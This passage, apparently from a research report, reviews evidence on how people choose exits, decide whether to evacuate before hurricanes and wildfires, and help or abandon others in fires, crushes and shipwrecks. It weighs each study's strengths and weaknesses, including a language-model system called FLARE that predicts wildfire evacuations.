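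In a university library in Auckland, by contrast, people tended to choose the exit that most others had already taken. In *Exploring occupant exit choices during fire drills and false alarm evacuations*, Tong, Bode and colleagues (2025) used security cameras to record 497 exit choices there during two unannounced drills and two false alarms. The tendency was about a third weaker in the drills than in the false alarms. These results don't necessarily contradict the basketball-court experiment, because an exit that many people have already used may have no queue, and those who left earlier may have chosen it for reasons the model doesn't include. The library's occupants also knew less about what was happening than volunteers in a planned experiment.

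Other people may have more influence when it is unclear whether an alarm is real. *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence* (Adetooto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fire alarm surprised 22 people working beside a member of the research team posing as a participant. The odds that someone left were about 22 times higher if the team member left than if she stayed. Because the sample was so small, the plausible range runs from just over one to more than 300, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

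### Adding smoke

Everyday records can't be used to estimate how much smoke affects people's choice of exit, but a survey can, at least for imagined smoke. Lovreglio, Fonzone and dell'Olio (2016), in *A Mixed Logit Model for Predicting Exit Choice during Building Evacuations*, showed 1,503 people around the world online videos of a virtual room with two exits. The videos varied the smoke, the emergency lighting, the distance to each exit, the number of people near each exit and near the viewer, and the flow of people through the exits. All of these factors significantly affected which exit people chose.

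Showing every possible combination would have made the survey far too long, so Lovreglio and colleagues first ran a pilot with 88 people to get rough estimates of the weights. They then used those estimates to select the scenarios that would let them measure the weights most precisely.

The survey also showed a high degree of what the researchers call behavioural uncertainty, which they divide into two kinds. The first is differences in how people perceive and value the same features, which a mixed logit can represent by letting the weights vary. The second is ordinary random variation in choices. A building designer who plans only for the average response could therefore misjudge how many people will use each exit.

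### Familiar exits and familiar people

The commuter's habit of leaving by the east exit may itself affect what she does in a fire. According to affiliative theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Sime, people under threat move towards familiar places and people. Tong and colleagues cite several studies, including Sime's 1985 work, in which people favoured exits they knew. In the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people, most of the crowd tried to leave through the familiar main entrance.

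An everyday record shows which exits someone knows, so routine data seems very useful here, but it may not show why they choose a familiar exit. They may trust it to lead outside or, like the commuter, they may use it out of habit or because they know of no other. A system that could point out a closer exit would need to know the reason, because ignorance is easy to correct and a real preference might be worth respecting. Someone heading towards a familiar person may have another motive, such as helping a relative.

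Later experiments have given mixed results. Kinateder and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more likely to choose a familiar exit, even when it was not the closest. In *Human exit route choice in virtual crowd evacuations*, Bode and Codling (2013) found no inherent preference for familiar routes when participants escaped from a virtual building alongside simulated people. But a treatment designed to cause stress made participants less likely to abandon a congested exit once they had started towards it. Someone who saw only their final choices might mistake this persistence for a preference for that exit.

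In the Auckland library, Tong and colleagues found that familiar exits were more attractive overall, especially on the ground floor, but less so in drills than in false alarms. These estimates look fragile. In a simpler model, familiarity made an exit less attractive. In the full model, a drill changed the weight on familiarity by −34, enough to reduce the probability of choosing a familiar exit almost to zero on most floors. An estimate this extreme often means that hardly anyone in one group made a particular choice, which leaves too little data to measure the strength of the effect.

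The researchers also had to assume that everyone knew the commonly used exits, since the cameras could not show who did. Both drills were on weekday mornings, while the false alarms were on a Saturday afternoon, with only two floors open, and a Thursday evening. Different visitors or levels of crowding could explain some of the apparent effect of a drill. The result is still important for using drills to predict behaviour in a fire, because the drills and false alarms happened in the same building with the same recorded message.

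### The case for studying people who are not in danger

Nobody in these experiments faced a real fire. Pictures, videos and mock evacuations involve no threat to life, and participants in a planned trial know the emergency isn't real. In an unannounced drill or a false alarm, people may briefly believe they are in danger, but many will suspect they aren't. At the Auckland library, staff in high-visibility jackets arrived before each drill to set off a smoke detector, which could have given the drill away.

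Researchers have good reasons to use these methods anyway. They cannot ethically expose people to a real fire, and footage of real evacuations is scarce. The available footage doesn't show what people knew or felt, and nobody controlled which exits were crowded. Haghani (2021), in *The notion of validity in experimental crowd dynamics*, argues that natural observations are not automatically better than experiments. If several possible causes changed at once, researchers may have no reliable finding to apply elsewhere. He points out that road-safety researchers have long used driving simulators, even though simulators differ from real roads.

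Haghani recommends different experimental designs for different purposes. An artificial layout is good for testing whether urgency always makes people follow the crowd, because one sound experiment can refute a universal claim. He says the model from the basketball-court experiment is unsuitable for prediction because the layout removed features that matter in real buildings. For prediction, he favours more natural layouts and repeated tests in different places. He reports similar results from models based on an earlier survey, a mock evacuation, and a later experiment with a new layout and different people.

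That agreement is reassuring about changes of layout, but it is little evidence about real danger, which all three lacked. Comparisons between virtual and physical settings also lack real danger, and even then the two settings don't always produce the same choices. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* (2024) describes a study of hotel evacuations in which Kobes and colleagues found that virtual and physical exit choices matched in some scenarios but not others.

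Some behaviour may not appear when researchers are watching. Haghani gives the example of someone who would push others aside in a terror attack but not in front of an experimenter. Haghani and colleagues also suspect that people in acute fear may consider fewer features than their models include, or rank them differently. A direct test would be to fit a model to the choices people make in pictures or drills and see whether it predicts the exits people took in footage of a real emergency.

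## Deciding whether to leave home in a hurricane or wildfire

Hurricanes return to the same coasts, so researchers can ask households what they would do in the next storm and later find out what they did. But deciding to leave home involves more steps than choosing an exit from a building. A household has to hear about the danger, believe it, think of somewhere to go and have a way of getting there. If any of these is missing, it may stay even though it values safety as much as the neighbours who left.

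### Why someone who values safety may stay

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on research into floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents to break the decision into steps. Suppose the commuter lives near the coast and would leave at once if she knew that a dangerous hurricane was coming and had a way out. She could still be at home when it arrives, either because she didn't know it was dangerous or because she had no way to leave.

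She first needs some sign of danger, which may be something she sees or hears, other people's behaviour, or a warning. Warnings don't reach everyone. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed the warnings on English-language radio. Along parts of the Oregon coast, mountains block the weather service's radio signal. Other warnings come too late to be much use. *Understanding People's Safety Perceptions During a Recent Evacuation* reports that 8.1% evacuated during or after Hurricane Ian's landfall in 2022, possibly because officials issued their orders late.

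If a warning does reach her, she has to notice and understand it. Lindell and Perry point out that not everyone knows what a "Saffir-Simpson Category" is (it rates hurricanes from 1, the weakest, to 5). She then has to decide whether the threat is real and whether it applies to her. People tend to keep treating their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not, so she may well assume that the storm will turn.

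Once a resident accepts that she is in danger, she has to work out how to respond. She might remember a plan, copy neighbours who are packing their cars, or follow official advice, and she will compare that option with staying put. In a survey about a hypothetical hurricane, *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* found that the best predictors of whether people intended to leave were the beliefs that leaving would reduce the harm to them and that they could get hurt at home. If she thinks the roads are as dangerous as the storm, staying will look like the safe choice.

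She also has to decide whether to go now. Leaving disrupts her life, so she may put it off while she looks for more information. Many people who receive hurricane warnings wait until the last minute, when traffic and bad weather have already slowed travel. If the warning was vague, she may keep looking for information until it is too late to act.

Someone who has firmly decided to leave may still not go. Her husband may have the only car, or she may be waiting for relatives, since families rarely evacuate until they have reunited or at least agreed where to meet. If she has a cat, she may have nowhere to take it, because shelters and most hotels do not allow pets (Whitehead, 2003, *Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior*).

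Small losses at each step can add up to keep most households from leaving. Suppose 95% of households receive the warning, 90% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it, 80% of those think it applies to them, 90% of those know of somewhere to go, and 90% of those can get there. Only 44% will leave, although every household would have left if it had got through all the steps. An analyst who fitted the choice formula to the outcome alone, with m = 1, would conclude that the average household preferred staying by about 0.23 units of utility.

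Lindell and Perry say that few people follow every step in sequence, and that people may leave without being told why if they completely trust the source telling them to go. They conclude from the research that bad responses to disasters come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. When people mean to leave and don't, obstacles seem to be the usual reason.

But an obstacle can conceal a preference. The hotel's rule keeps the commuter at home only because she won't leave without her cat, and a neighbour who cares less about his cat leaves despite the same rule. Her staying therefore reflects both her values and the options she has. If a shelter accepted cats in the next storm, she would leave even though her values hadn't changed, and a forecaster who had recorded her as someone who stays would wrongly predict that she would stay again.

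### What predicts leaving

If poor information is the main problem, warnings should predict who leaves better than personal traits do. *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) pooled 35 studies of real hurricane evacuations and 11 of hypothetical ones. The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. For example, if half of all households received an official warning and half left, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that 68% of the warned households and 32% of the others left.

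| | Real evacuations | Hypothetical evacuations |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Seeing friends or neighbours leave | 0.32 | – |
| Expecting death or injury | 0.22 | – |
| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Expecting wind damage | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Expecting flood damage | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Storm intensity | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Previous hurricane experience | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Income | 0.01 | 0.00 |
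| Age | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Owning the home | −0.10 | 0.06 |

Warnings and other people's departures predict evacuation much better than income and age, which routine data often include but which have almost no predictive value here. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), the published version of the review, expanded the set to 38 studies of real evacuations and found similar effects in real and hypothetical evacuations for 10 of the 17 variables compared.

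Studies of real and hypothetical evacuations can differ even if people's values are the same in both. Storm intensity seems to matter four times as much in hypothetical evacuations as in real ones. But people in a study of one hurricane all faced much the same storm, whereas researchers who write scenarios can vary its strength widely. A correlation depends on how much a feature varies in the data as well as on how much people care about it, so the low figure for real storms doesn't show that people ignore intensity. The problem is more severe when danger is always zero, because then we can't learn from people's choices how much they care about it.

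The figure for official warnings is harder to interpret. Real orders tend to go to the most exposed places and to arrive with other signs of danger, such as businesses closing, so some of the effect attributed to the orders may come from these other factors. People who left may also be more likely to remember receiving an order. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues questioned over 1,600 people in Florida as Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, and again about a month after the storm. Their early analysis suggested that many misunderstood which orders applied to them. In the same PreventionWeb article, Silver reports that almost half of those who left did not live under a mandatory order.

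In that survey, the best predictor of leaving was how much risk people thought they faced. *Hurricane Threat and Evacuation Intentions* describes a smaller study of 95 people interviewed while under a hurricane warning. The strongest predictors of whether they intended to evacuate were perceived risk and the belief that they were influenced by others. Perceived risk also accounted for the influence of many background traits, so age or experience may affect people's plans mainly by changing how dangerous they think the storm is.

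Results also varied widely between studies around these averages. The correlation between official warnings and leaving ranged from −0.04 to 0.64, and the correlation between having children at home and leaving ranged from −0.24 to 0.45. A planner who used either correlation from one hurricane to predict who would leave in the next could be badly wrong.

### The same households before and after

Whitehead recorded whether people intended to leave home in a hurricane and then whether the same people did. In January 1999, interviewers telephoned 1,029 households on the North Carolina coast and asked whether they had left home because of Hurricane Bonnie the previous August. The interviewers then described an approaching hurricane of a randomly chosen category and asked whether the household would leave on hearing of a hurricane watch. They asked anyone who said no to suppose there was a voluntary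 evacuation order, and then a mandatory one. Hurricanes Dennis and Floyd arrived later that year, and the interviewers reached 565 of the households again.

Whitehead fitted one choice model to what people did during Hurricane Bonnie and another to what they said they would do. Most of the weights that clearly mattered in both, such as those on evacuation orders, mobile homes and pets, differed by less than 15% between the models. Extra noise in one set of choices would have shrunk all its weights together, so the close match also suggests that the real and imagined choices were about equally noisy.

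The test is the same kind as the one for exit choices in the previous section. Forcing all twelve shared parameters to be equal for real and imagined storms gave a statistic of 15.6, well below the 21 needed to reject equality. However, the fit improved when three of them were allowed to differ. These were the weight on flood risk, the weight on being female, and the constant, which represents a household's readiness to leave apart from the other factors in the model. People seem to have made roughly the same trade-offs in a real storm as in an imagined one, but the lower constant for real choices suggests they were less ready to leave.

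The forecasts show the same thing, at least for the weaker storm.

| | Predicted from intentions | Actually left |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis (category 1) | 22% | 14% |
| Floyd, treated as category 3 | 31% | 34% |
| Floyd, treated as category 4 | 48% | 34% |

Floyd approached as a category 4 storm and weakened on the way, so the right forecast depends on which category people thought they faced. Replacing the constant for imagined choices with the one for real choices removed most of the error for Dennis, but raised the error for Floyd, when treated as a category 3 storm, to about eight percentage points. Whitehead admits that a good correction is easier to find when the outcome is already known.

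One of the paper's referees thought the comparison was close to trivial, because these households had just been through Hurricane Bonnie and were predicting a choice they had recently made. Whitehead replies that 54% of them had no evacuation plan at the time of the first survey, and that they had little experience of the strongest storms. This reply is somewhat convincing for Floyd and less so for Dennis. The forecasts are also averages, so a household that said it would leave but stayed could cancel out one that said it would stay but left. Households that had left for Bonnie were also harder to find for the second survey, which may have biased the sample towards people who stay.

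The study shows that weights can carry over from a described hurricane to a real one, among people who know hurricanes. Its main limitation for this report is that it includes no data on routine behaviour. Weights learned from the same families' shopping or commuting might do much worse.

### Learning from one fire to predict another

More than 200,000 people received evacuation orders in the Southern California wildfires of January 2025, according to *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Officials managing an evacuation that large need to predict who will leave, and they probably have data only from earlier fires. Chen and colleagues built a system called FLARE to make such predictions, using surveys of people who had lived through the 2018 Carr and 2019 Kincade fires in California and the 2021 Marshall fire in Colorado. The Kincade survey had 270 usable responses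 and the Marshall survey had 334. The paper gives the Carr figure as 284 in one place and 500 in another.

FLARE puts Lindell and Perry's model to work inside a language model:

1. A regression picks out the survey answers that best predict how much danger people saw to themselves and to their homes.
2. A classifier guesses which of four patterns of reasoning best suits the person.
3. The language model describes her likely view of the danger and scores it from 1 to 5.
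4. It then predicts whether she left, after reading about similar people it had misjudged in training and its own notes on what went wrong.

The best version, which used Claude 3.5, was right about 89.5% of the respondents held out for testing from all three surveys. Conventional methods were right about 70% to 74%, but a rule that everyone leaves would have done about as well, because about three-quarters of all respondents had left. In a version using GPT-4o, omitting the step about perceived danger cut accuracy from 82% to 77%, so modelling people's beliefs seems to help somewhat.

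Chen and colleagues also tested FLARE on a fire it had not learned from, but only with the Kincade and Marshall surveys. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply the following numbers of correct predictions for the Claude version.

| Fire tested | Learned from the same fire | Learned from the other fire | Rule that everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kincade (81 people) | 75 | 62 | 66 |
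| Marshall (100 people) | 91 | 87 | 61 |

FLARE lost very little accuracy when transferred to the Marshall fire. When transferred to the Kincade fire, it lost enough that the crude rule of predicting that everyone leaves was right about four more of the 81 people, though a gap that small could easily be chance. FLARE probably did worse there because only 54% of the Marshall respondents had left, against 81% of the Kincade respondents, so a system trained on Marshall predicted that too many people would stay. Of the 30 people it predicted would stay at Kincade, 17 had left. But it also identified 13 of the 15 who stayed, while the crude rule identified none, so FLARE would be much more useful to an official deciding which doors to knock on.

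The difference in departures between the two fires may reflect how much notice residents had rather than what Californians and Coloradans value. Officials near the Kincade fire issued orders zone by zone, starting three days after the fire began. The Marshall fire started in the morning and forced more than 30,000 people out that same day, leaving many residents with far less notice.

These results are not yet forecasts, because they rely on people's memories of how things had seemed during the fire. The Kincade survey took place about a year after the fire, and the Marshall survey about five months after. People who fled may remember more danger than they felt at the time. An official trying to predict evacuations during a fire would also not have the survey answers. FLARE tended to give moderate scores to people who had perceived very high or very low danger, and Chen and colleagues note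 that such extremes often drive the decision.

Household traits might be a more practical basis for prediction because officials could collect them in advance. Polock, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, analysed 853 responses to an online survey of people in fire-prone parts of California, Colorado and Oregon. Their models predicted the means of transport with 86% to 89% accuracy, but predicted whether a household left early or late with at most 62% accuracy. They conclude that household traits largely determine how people travel, whereas timing depends on smoke, alerts and other conditions on the day.

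The second half of that conclusion is plausible, but the first rests on a misleading comparison, because nearly everyone goes by car. Polock and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures accuracy beyond chance and is zero for guessing and one for perfect prediction. It was 0.15 to 0.22 for transport and reached 0.24 for timing, so household traits hardly predict either by this measure. The model with 89% accuracy on transport would have scored about 87% by chance alone. Polock and colleagues do not make clear whether respondents were describing evacuations they had made or ones they expected to make.

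### How much is information and means

Nobody has directly measured how much of the difference between routine and emergency behaviour comes from information and means, and how much from values. Polock and colleagues cite a study of a wildfire in Israel, in which Toledo and colleagues found that people's travel differed significantly from their routine. We would expect this if people wanted the same things as before and had learned that a fire was coming.

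The case for information is fairly strong. Warnings, other people's departures and beliefs about danger predict leaving better than any personal trait that Huang examined. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) describes two cyclones that struck the same area of the Indian state of Odisha. The first, in 1999, had winds of 155 miles an hour and killed 10,000 people. The second, in 2013, had winds of 140 miles an hour and killed 14. The second storm was a little weaker, but better warnings, transport and shelters are a much likelier explanation for the drop in deaths than a change in how much people valued their lives.

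The evidence that lack of money or transport keeps people at home is more mixed. If these were the main obstacles, richer households should leave more often, but in hurricanes they don't. Concern about traffic had a correlation of only 0.05 with leaving, and concern about the cost of evacuating had one of 0.08. Both are slightly positive, whereas an obstacle should make people less likely to leave. However, only a few studies looked at either concern, and in Huang's own data from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, expected obstacles were among the most direct influences on the decision. Lack of a car may also be decisive for the few households without one but barely affect a correlation across a whole coast.

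Some people stay because of their values. According to research that Polock and colleagues review, full-time rural residents are more inclined to remain and defend their property from wildfire, especially if they think the house can withstand it. Some of them have been warned and have a truck to leave in, but still prefer to stay. Values may also affect beliefs. Someone who hates the thought of leaving home may be quicker to decide that the storm will miss, and would then appear poorly informed in a survey.

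The best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, accounts for only 13% of the variation in who leaves. Information is therefore the largest identified part of the gap, but not necessarily most of it. Whitehead's results suggest that people's trade-offs are fairly stable once they are thinking about a hurricane. They were less ready to leave in a real storm, possibly because of obstacles they hadn't imagined, a forecast that looked less frightening than the interviewer's description, or a stronger attachment to home than they expected.

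Phone-location records could help because they cover the same person's movements in ordinary weeks and during an evacuation. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues that uses large-scale GPS data to estimate who evacuated in a wildfire and when. But location records don't show whether someone who stayed home never heard the warning, had no car or chose to defend the house.

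## Helping, norms and self-interest in disasters

Emergencies also force people to choose between their own safety and someone else's. Suppose a commuter sees that a passenger has fallen on the station stairs, and she values each unit of a stranger's welfare at a fifth of a unit of her own. On an ordinary morning, helping him up lowers her welfare by 1 unit and saves him 10, so her net gain from helping is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. With m = 1, she stops 73% of the time. In a fire, helping might save him 200 units, which she values at 40. She will almost certainly stop if the risk to her is equivalent to losing 20 units, and almost certainly run past if it is equivalent to losing 50.

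Her concern for him is the same in all three cases. If people stop helping each other in a disaster, they may care as much as before but find helping harder or riskier. Sociologists and economists have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions about how much people care about others from how they behave in disasters, and the two groups have often disagreed with each other.

### What sociologists mean by panic

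In everyday speech, panic often just means extreme fear. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, distinguishes this from a second meaning, in which people flee and set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves. Under the second definition, someone who runs from a collapsing building isn't panicking, however frightened she is. In a choice model, this kind of panic would mean that the weight a person puts on other people's welfare had dropped to about zero.

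Researchers think panic requires an unusual combination of conditions. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four: people think they are about to be trapped, the ways out seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People who know they cannot escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic.

Quarantelli, co-founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, believes panic is very rare. He told the sociologist Lee Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of it. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, agrees, but admits that nobody has the full survey of disasters needed to show this statistically. The centre's studies include many floods, earthquakes and tornadoes, in which people seldom have to compete for an exit. A fairer test would count only events that met the four conditions.

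Some reports of panic turn out to be false. After a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident, other media reported widespread panic within an hour. Quarantelli describes a survey by Rosengren and colleagues, which found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

### Roles and ties in the Beverly Hills fire

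The fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky on 28 May 1977 is a harder case for the sociologists because people were running out of time and exits. It killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room, nearly twice the 617 the fire marshal had approved. The room had three exits, and one soon led into smoke and fire.

According to Clarke's summary of the sociologist Norris Johnson's findings, people lined up calmly at the other two exits. When smoke and flames entered the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front or drag them aside. They helped friends and family first.

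Many employees also carried on with something like their normal jobs. In one questionnaire, 86% of respondents said an employee had helped them find the exit they used (Young, 2024, *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*). Young also read 344 statements that survivors gave to the police, in which some waiting staff described going back to "their" tables to get those customers out. One manager made sure three of his staff were safe, and a band's manager ushered out the singers.

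Seven employees mentioned fetching their purses but said nothing about customers. Several of them served cocktails and one was a cashier. Young concludes that staff divided most clearly by whether they received tips, and that those who waited on tables had the most reason to look after customers. Seven statements are weak evidence, especially as the police did not ask about this directly. But if Young is right, a record of who serves which table might predict who helps whom in a fire better than a general measure of kindness.

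Keeping to everyday roles can also be dangerous. A customer's role is to sit and wait for service. At the club, a busser told one couple to leave, but their server told them to sit down and only later told them to leave. A grand jury blamed the deaths on the victims' "panic", yet it also noted that people in the Cabaret Room had stayed in their seats after being told to go (US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky* quotes a newspaper's summary). Staying seated is close to the opposite of panic. Clarke thinks more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

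Young has also built a simulation in which people respond to fire, smoke and their ties to one another, but do not panic. For the 2003 Station nightclub fire, it predicted 111 deaths on average, compared with the actual 100. A comparison with an earlier model by Eric Best, which had no groups, weakens this result as evidence that people acted on their social ties.

| | Deaths | Left by the kitchen exit | Left by the main exit |
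|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fire | 100 | 17 | 128 |
| Young's model, with social ties | 111 | 9 | 137 |
| Best's model, without groups | 108 | 164 | 119 |

Best's model predicted the number of deaths slightly more accurately, but it predicted almost ten times too many people leaving through the kitchen. The data on exits therefore give some support to including social ties, although the two models also differ in other ways. They don't show that nobody panicked, because a model that included some panic might fit just as well.

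### How strangers become a group

Most people at the supper club had come with someone they knew or were responsible for customers. Passengers on a commuter train usually have no such ties, so they are a better test of whether people will help strangers. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues argue that danger itself can create a tie. *Are we in this together?* sets out their model, which runs roughly as follows:

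1. People begin as a physical crowd, with little in common except where they are.
2. A threat affects all of them, which gives them a sense of common fate.
3. They come to see themselves as members of one group, and this new identity overrides the others they might have had.
4. They support other members of the crowd because they now count them as "us".

The third step comes from self-categorisation theory, which holds that people sometimes think of themselves as interchangeable members of a group rather than as separate individuals. *From Mindless Masses to Small Groups* explains that this can happen without any earlier relationship or conversation.

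The best-known evidence comes from the London bombings of 7 July 2005, when three explosions on the Underground and one on a bus killed 56 people, including the bombers, and injured over 700. Many survivors were stuck underground for a time, out of contact with the emergency services. Drury's team gathered accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Most people there were commuters among strangers, but *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that help was common and was associated with a sense of shared identity.

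In *Everyone for themselves*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies and compared those who had identified strongly with the crowd to those who had not. The results broadly supported the idea that a shared identity increases solidarity and can arise from the emergency itself.

Mawson (2005) offers a rival explanation that, like Sime's affiliative theory, emphasises attachment to familiar people. Mawson adds that people are more likely to flee when they are alone or among strangers. This explanation fits the supper club well but the London bombings less well, since people there helped strangers.

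If Drury is right, predictions from routine data would badly underestimate how much people will help. A commuter who ignores the other passengers every morning gives no hint that she would bandage one of them after an attack. An analyst could say either that she put more weight on strangers, or that she put the same weight on members of her own group and the group grew to include the whole carriage. The second explanation implies, more specifically, that she will favour people who share the danger over equally needy people who don't. This is hard to test with interviews of survivors of a single attack.

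### The people who cannot be interviewed

The most obvious weakness in this research is that only survivors can be interviewed, which can undercount people who pushed. Suppose 1,000 people are in a fire. A hundred get stuck in a jammed corridor, where everyone pushes and only ten survive, and the other 900 walk out without pushing. About one in ninety survivors pushed, compared with one in ten of everyone in the fire. In the Cabaret Room, all the deaths occurred near the two side exits, where any fighting to get out would probably have been worst.

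The bias can also go the other way, because helping is dangerous. If half of a crowd stops to help, and 60% of the helpers survive compared with 90% of everyone else, only 40% of the survivors will be helpers. Young cites Donald and Canter, who studied the King's Cross Underground fire and found that those who died had behaved much like those who survived. This finding is reassuring, but it comes from only one fire.

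Survivors may also describe themselves as kinder than they were. In the comparison of 21 survivors, the evidence on group identity and on helping came from the same interviews, so someone who remembered the event fondly as a time when people pulled together might exaggerate both. Helping could also be a cause of group identity rather than a result of it, if being helped by a stranger makes a person feel part of a group.

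Survivors' own accounts can exaggerate panic too. After American Airlines Flight 1420 crashed in Arkansas in 1999, one passenger said that "panic set in". Clarke points out that the same man then described working with several others to try to widen a hole in the fuselage, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight people out before him.

Deadly crushes seem to be the clearest counterexample. In 1979, 11 people died outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, where about 8,000 had been waiting to get in. In *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, Johnson (1987) used interviews with concertgoers and police to argue that panic did not cause the deaths. About 25 people fell, and those nearby tried to form a protective ring around them, but the crowd behind kept pushing without knowing anyone was on the ground. An observer who inferred preferences from the pushing would conclude that these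 people cared more about their seats than about strangers' lives, when most of them could not see what was happening.

Crushes therefore don't refute the sociologists, but ignorance doesn't explain every case of selfishness. Clarke accepts that some of the flight from the Tokyo firestorm in the Second World War was uncontrolled. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, suggests that people who become aggressive and selfish do so because they have come to believe the usual rules of civility no longer apply. If so, someone who is happy to queue while others do might start pushing once they stop, even though she cares about them as much as before.

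### Two ships and the question of time

Shipwrecks avoid some of these problems because passenger and crew lists often record who died as well as who lived. In 2010, the economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the *Titanic*, which took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912, with the *Lusitania*, which sank in about 18 minutes after a German torpedo hit it in 1915. The ships carried similar mixes of passengers, and neither crew could get everyone into lifeboats. Both captains ordered that women and children go first.

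Science News (2010) and HeraldNet's *Women and children first?* report the following differences in the chance of survival.

| | *Titanic* | *Lusitania* |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +53 | No advantage |
| Males aged 16 to 35, compared with others | −7 | +8 |
| First-class passengers, compared with others | +44 | No advantage |

These figures, given as percentages in the articles, are presumably percentage points, because women on the *Titanic* were more than three times as likely to survive as men.

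Frey and his colleagues argue that when a ship sinks in minutes, people act on instinct and the strong save themselves, whereas a slow sinking leaves time for norms such as "women and children first" to take effect. The behavioural economist Colin Camerer found this persuasive, and told Science News that "coordinating and respecting norms takes time". If they are right, forecasters could use everyday evidence about people's manners and loyalties to predict behaviour in slow emergencies, but not in fast ones. Laboratory studies of generosity under stress, covered later, can test the idea under more controlled conditions.

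Two ships are a very small sample, though, and they differed in more than how long they took to sink. The *Lusitania* listed so badly that the crew could not launch all of its boats, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* notes. Men on the *Lusitania* may have been as willing to give up their places as men on the *Titanic*, but had fewer places to give up.

### Eighteen shipwrecks

For *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012), Elinder and Erixson collected data on 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving over 15,000 people. They left the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* out of their main analysis because the theories they wanted to test came from those two ships.

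On the other 16 ships, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and children appear to have had the lowest survival rate. Across all 18 disasters, women had a clear survival advantage on two ships and a clear disadvantage on 11, and there was no clear difference on the other five. Nine of 16 captains went down with their ships. Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave when their lives are at stake.

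They found no sign that women did worse when a ship sank quickly. They counted a sinking as quick if it took less than 30 minutes on a ship of average size, and allowed proportionally more time for larger ships. In their fullest model, women's relative chance of survival was 3.2 points higher on ships that sank quickly, a difference that could easily be chance. The reported figures are roughly compatible with anything from 5 points lower to 12 points higher. That range could include a small effect of time, but it rules out one as large as the gap between the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*.

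HMS *Birkenhead*, the only ship besides the *Titanic* on which women survived at a higher rate than men, also sank quickly. But women made up only 1.4% of its passengers, so letting them go first would have reduced the men's chances of survival very little.

The captain's orders may matter more. Only five of the 18 captains are known to have ordered women and children first, three of them in the main sample. A simple comparison within that sample shows almost no benefit to women from the order. But British captains gave it more often, and women fared worse on British ships for other reasons. After adjusting for this and several other factors, Elinder and Erixson estimated that the order improved women's relative chance of survival by 9.6 percentage points. That estimate deserves some caution because it depends on only three ships, and people aboard the same ship are not really independent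 evidence about the effect of its captain's order.

Elinder and Erixson take the result to mean that women's treatment depended on the captain's policy and not on the men's moral sentiments. On the *Titanic*, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. A man who cared only about himself might well step back from a lifeboat if he expected to be shot for getting in. An analyst who treated his behaviour as evidence of concern for others would overestimate how much he valued their lives, and would wrongly predict the same restraint on a ship where no officers were present.

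An order could also work without any threat. Some men may be willing to wait if they know the others will, and an order gives them a reason to expect that. Either way, a model of emergency choices probably needs to include the presence of someone in charge, which records of shopping or commuting hardly contain. That presence cannot fully explain how people behave, since the *Lusitania*'s captain gave the same order and women there had no advantage.

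### Why survival is a poor measure of preference

Passenger lists record who survived a shipwreck but not what people chose to do, so they don't directly test Torgler's claim to reporters that people reveal their true preferences in extreme situations. Survival usually depends on reaching the deck and then finding a place in a boat. The table gives three invented ships where men's treatment of women differs greatly from ship to ship, yet all three have about the survival rates that Elinder and Erixson found.

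| | Reach the deck (men / women) | Get a place once there (men / women) | Survive (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men push women aside | 60% / 60% | 58% / 30% | 35% / 18% |
| Men neither push nor give way | 80% / 40% | 44% / 44% | 35% / 18% |
| Men let women go first | 90% / 30% | 39% / 60% | 35% / 18% |

Elinder and Erixson recognise this difficulty. *Every man for himself*, an earlier version of their study, notes that escaping a sinking ship depends on moving quickly through corridors and stairs. The ship's list, crowding and debris can make this difficult, and men's greater strength helps them do it. Elinder and Erixson accept that a small disadvantage for women would be hard to interpret, but treat a large one as evidence that men rarely followed the norm. The third ship shows that even a large disadvantage is compatible with men following the norm, as long as few enough women reached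 the deck. Finding out whether any real ship was like this would require evidence about what happened on deck.

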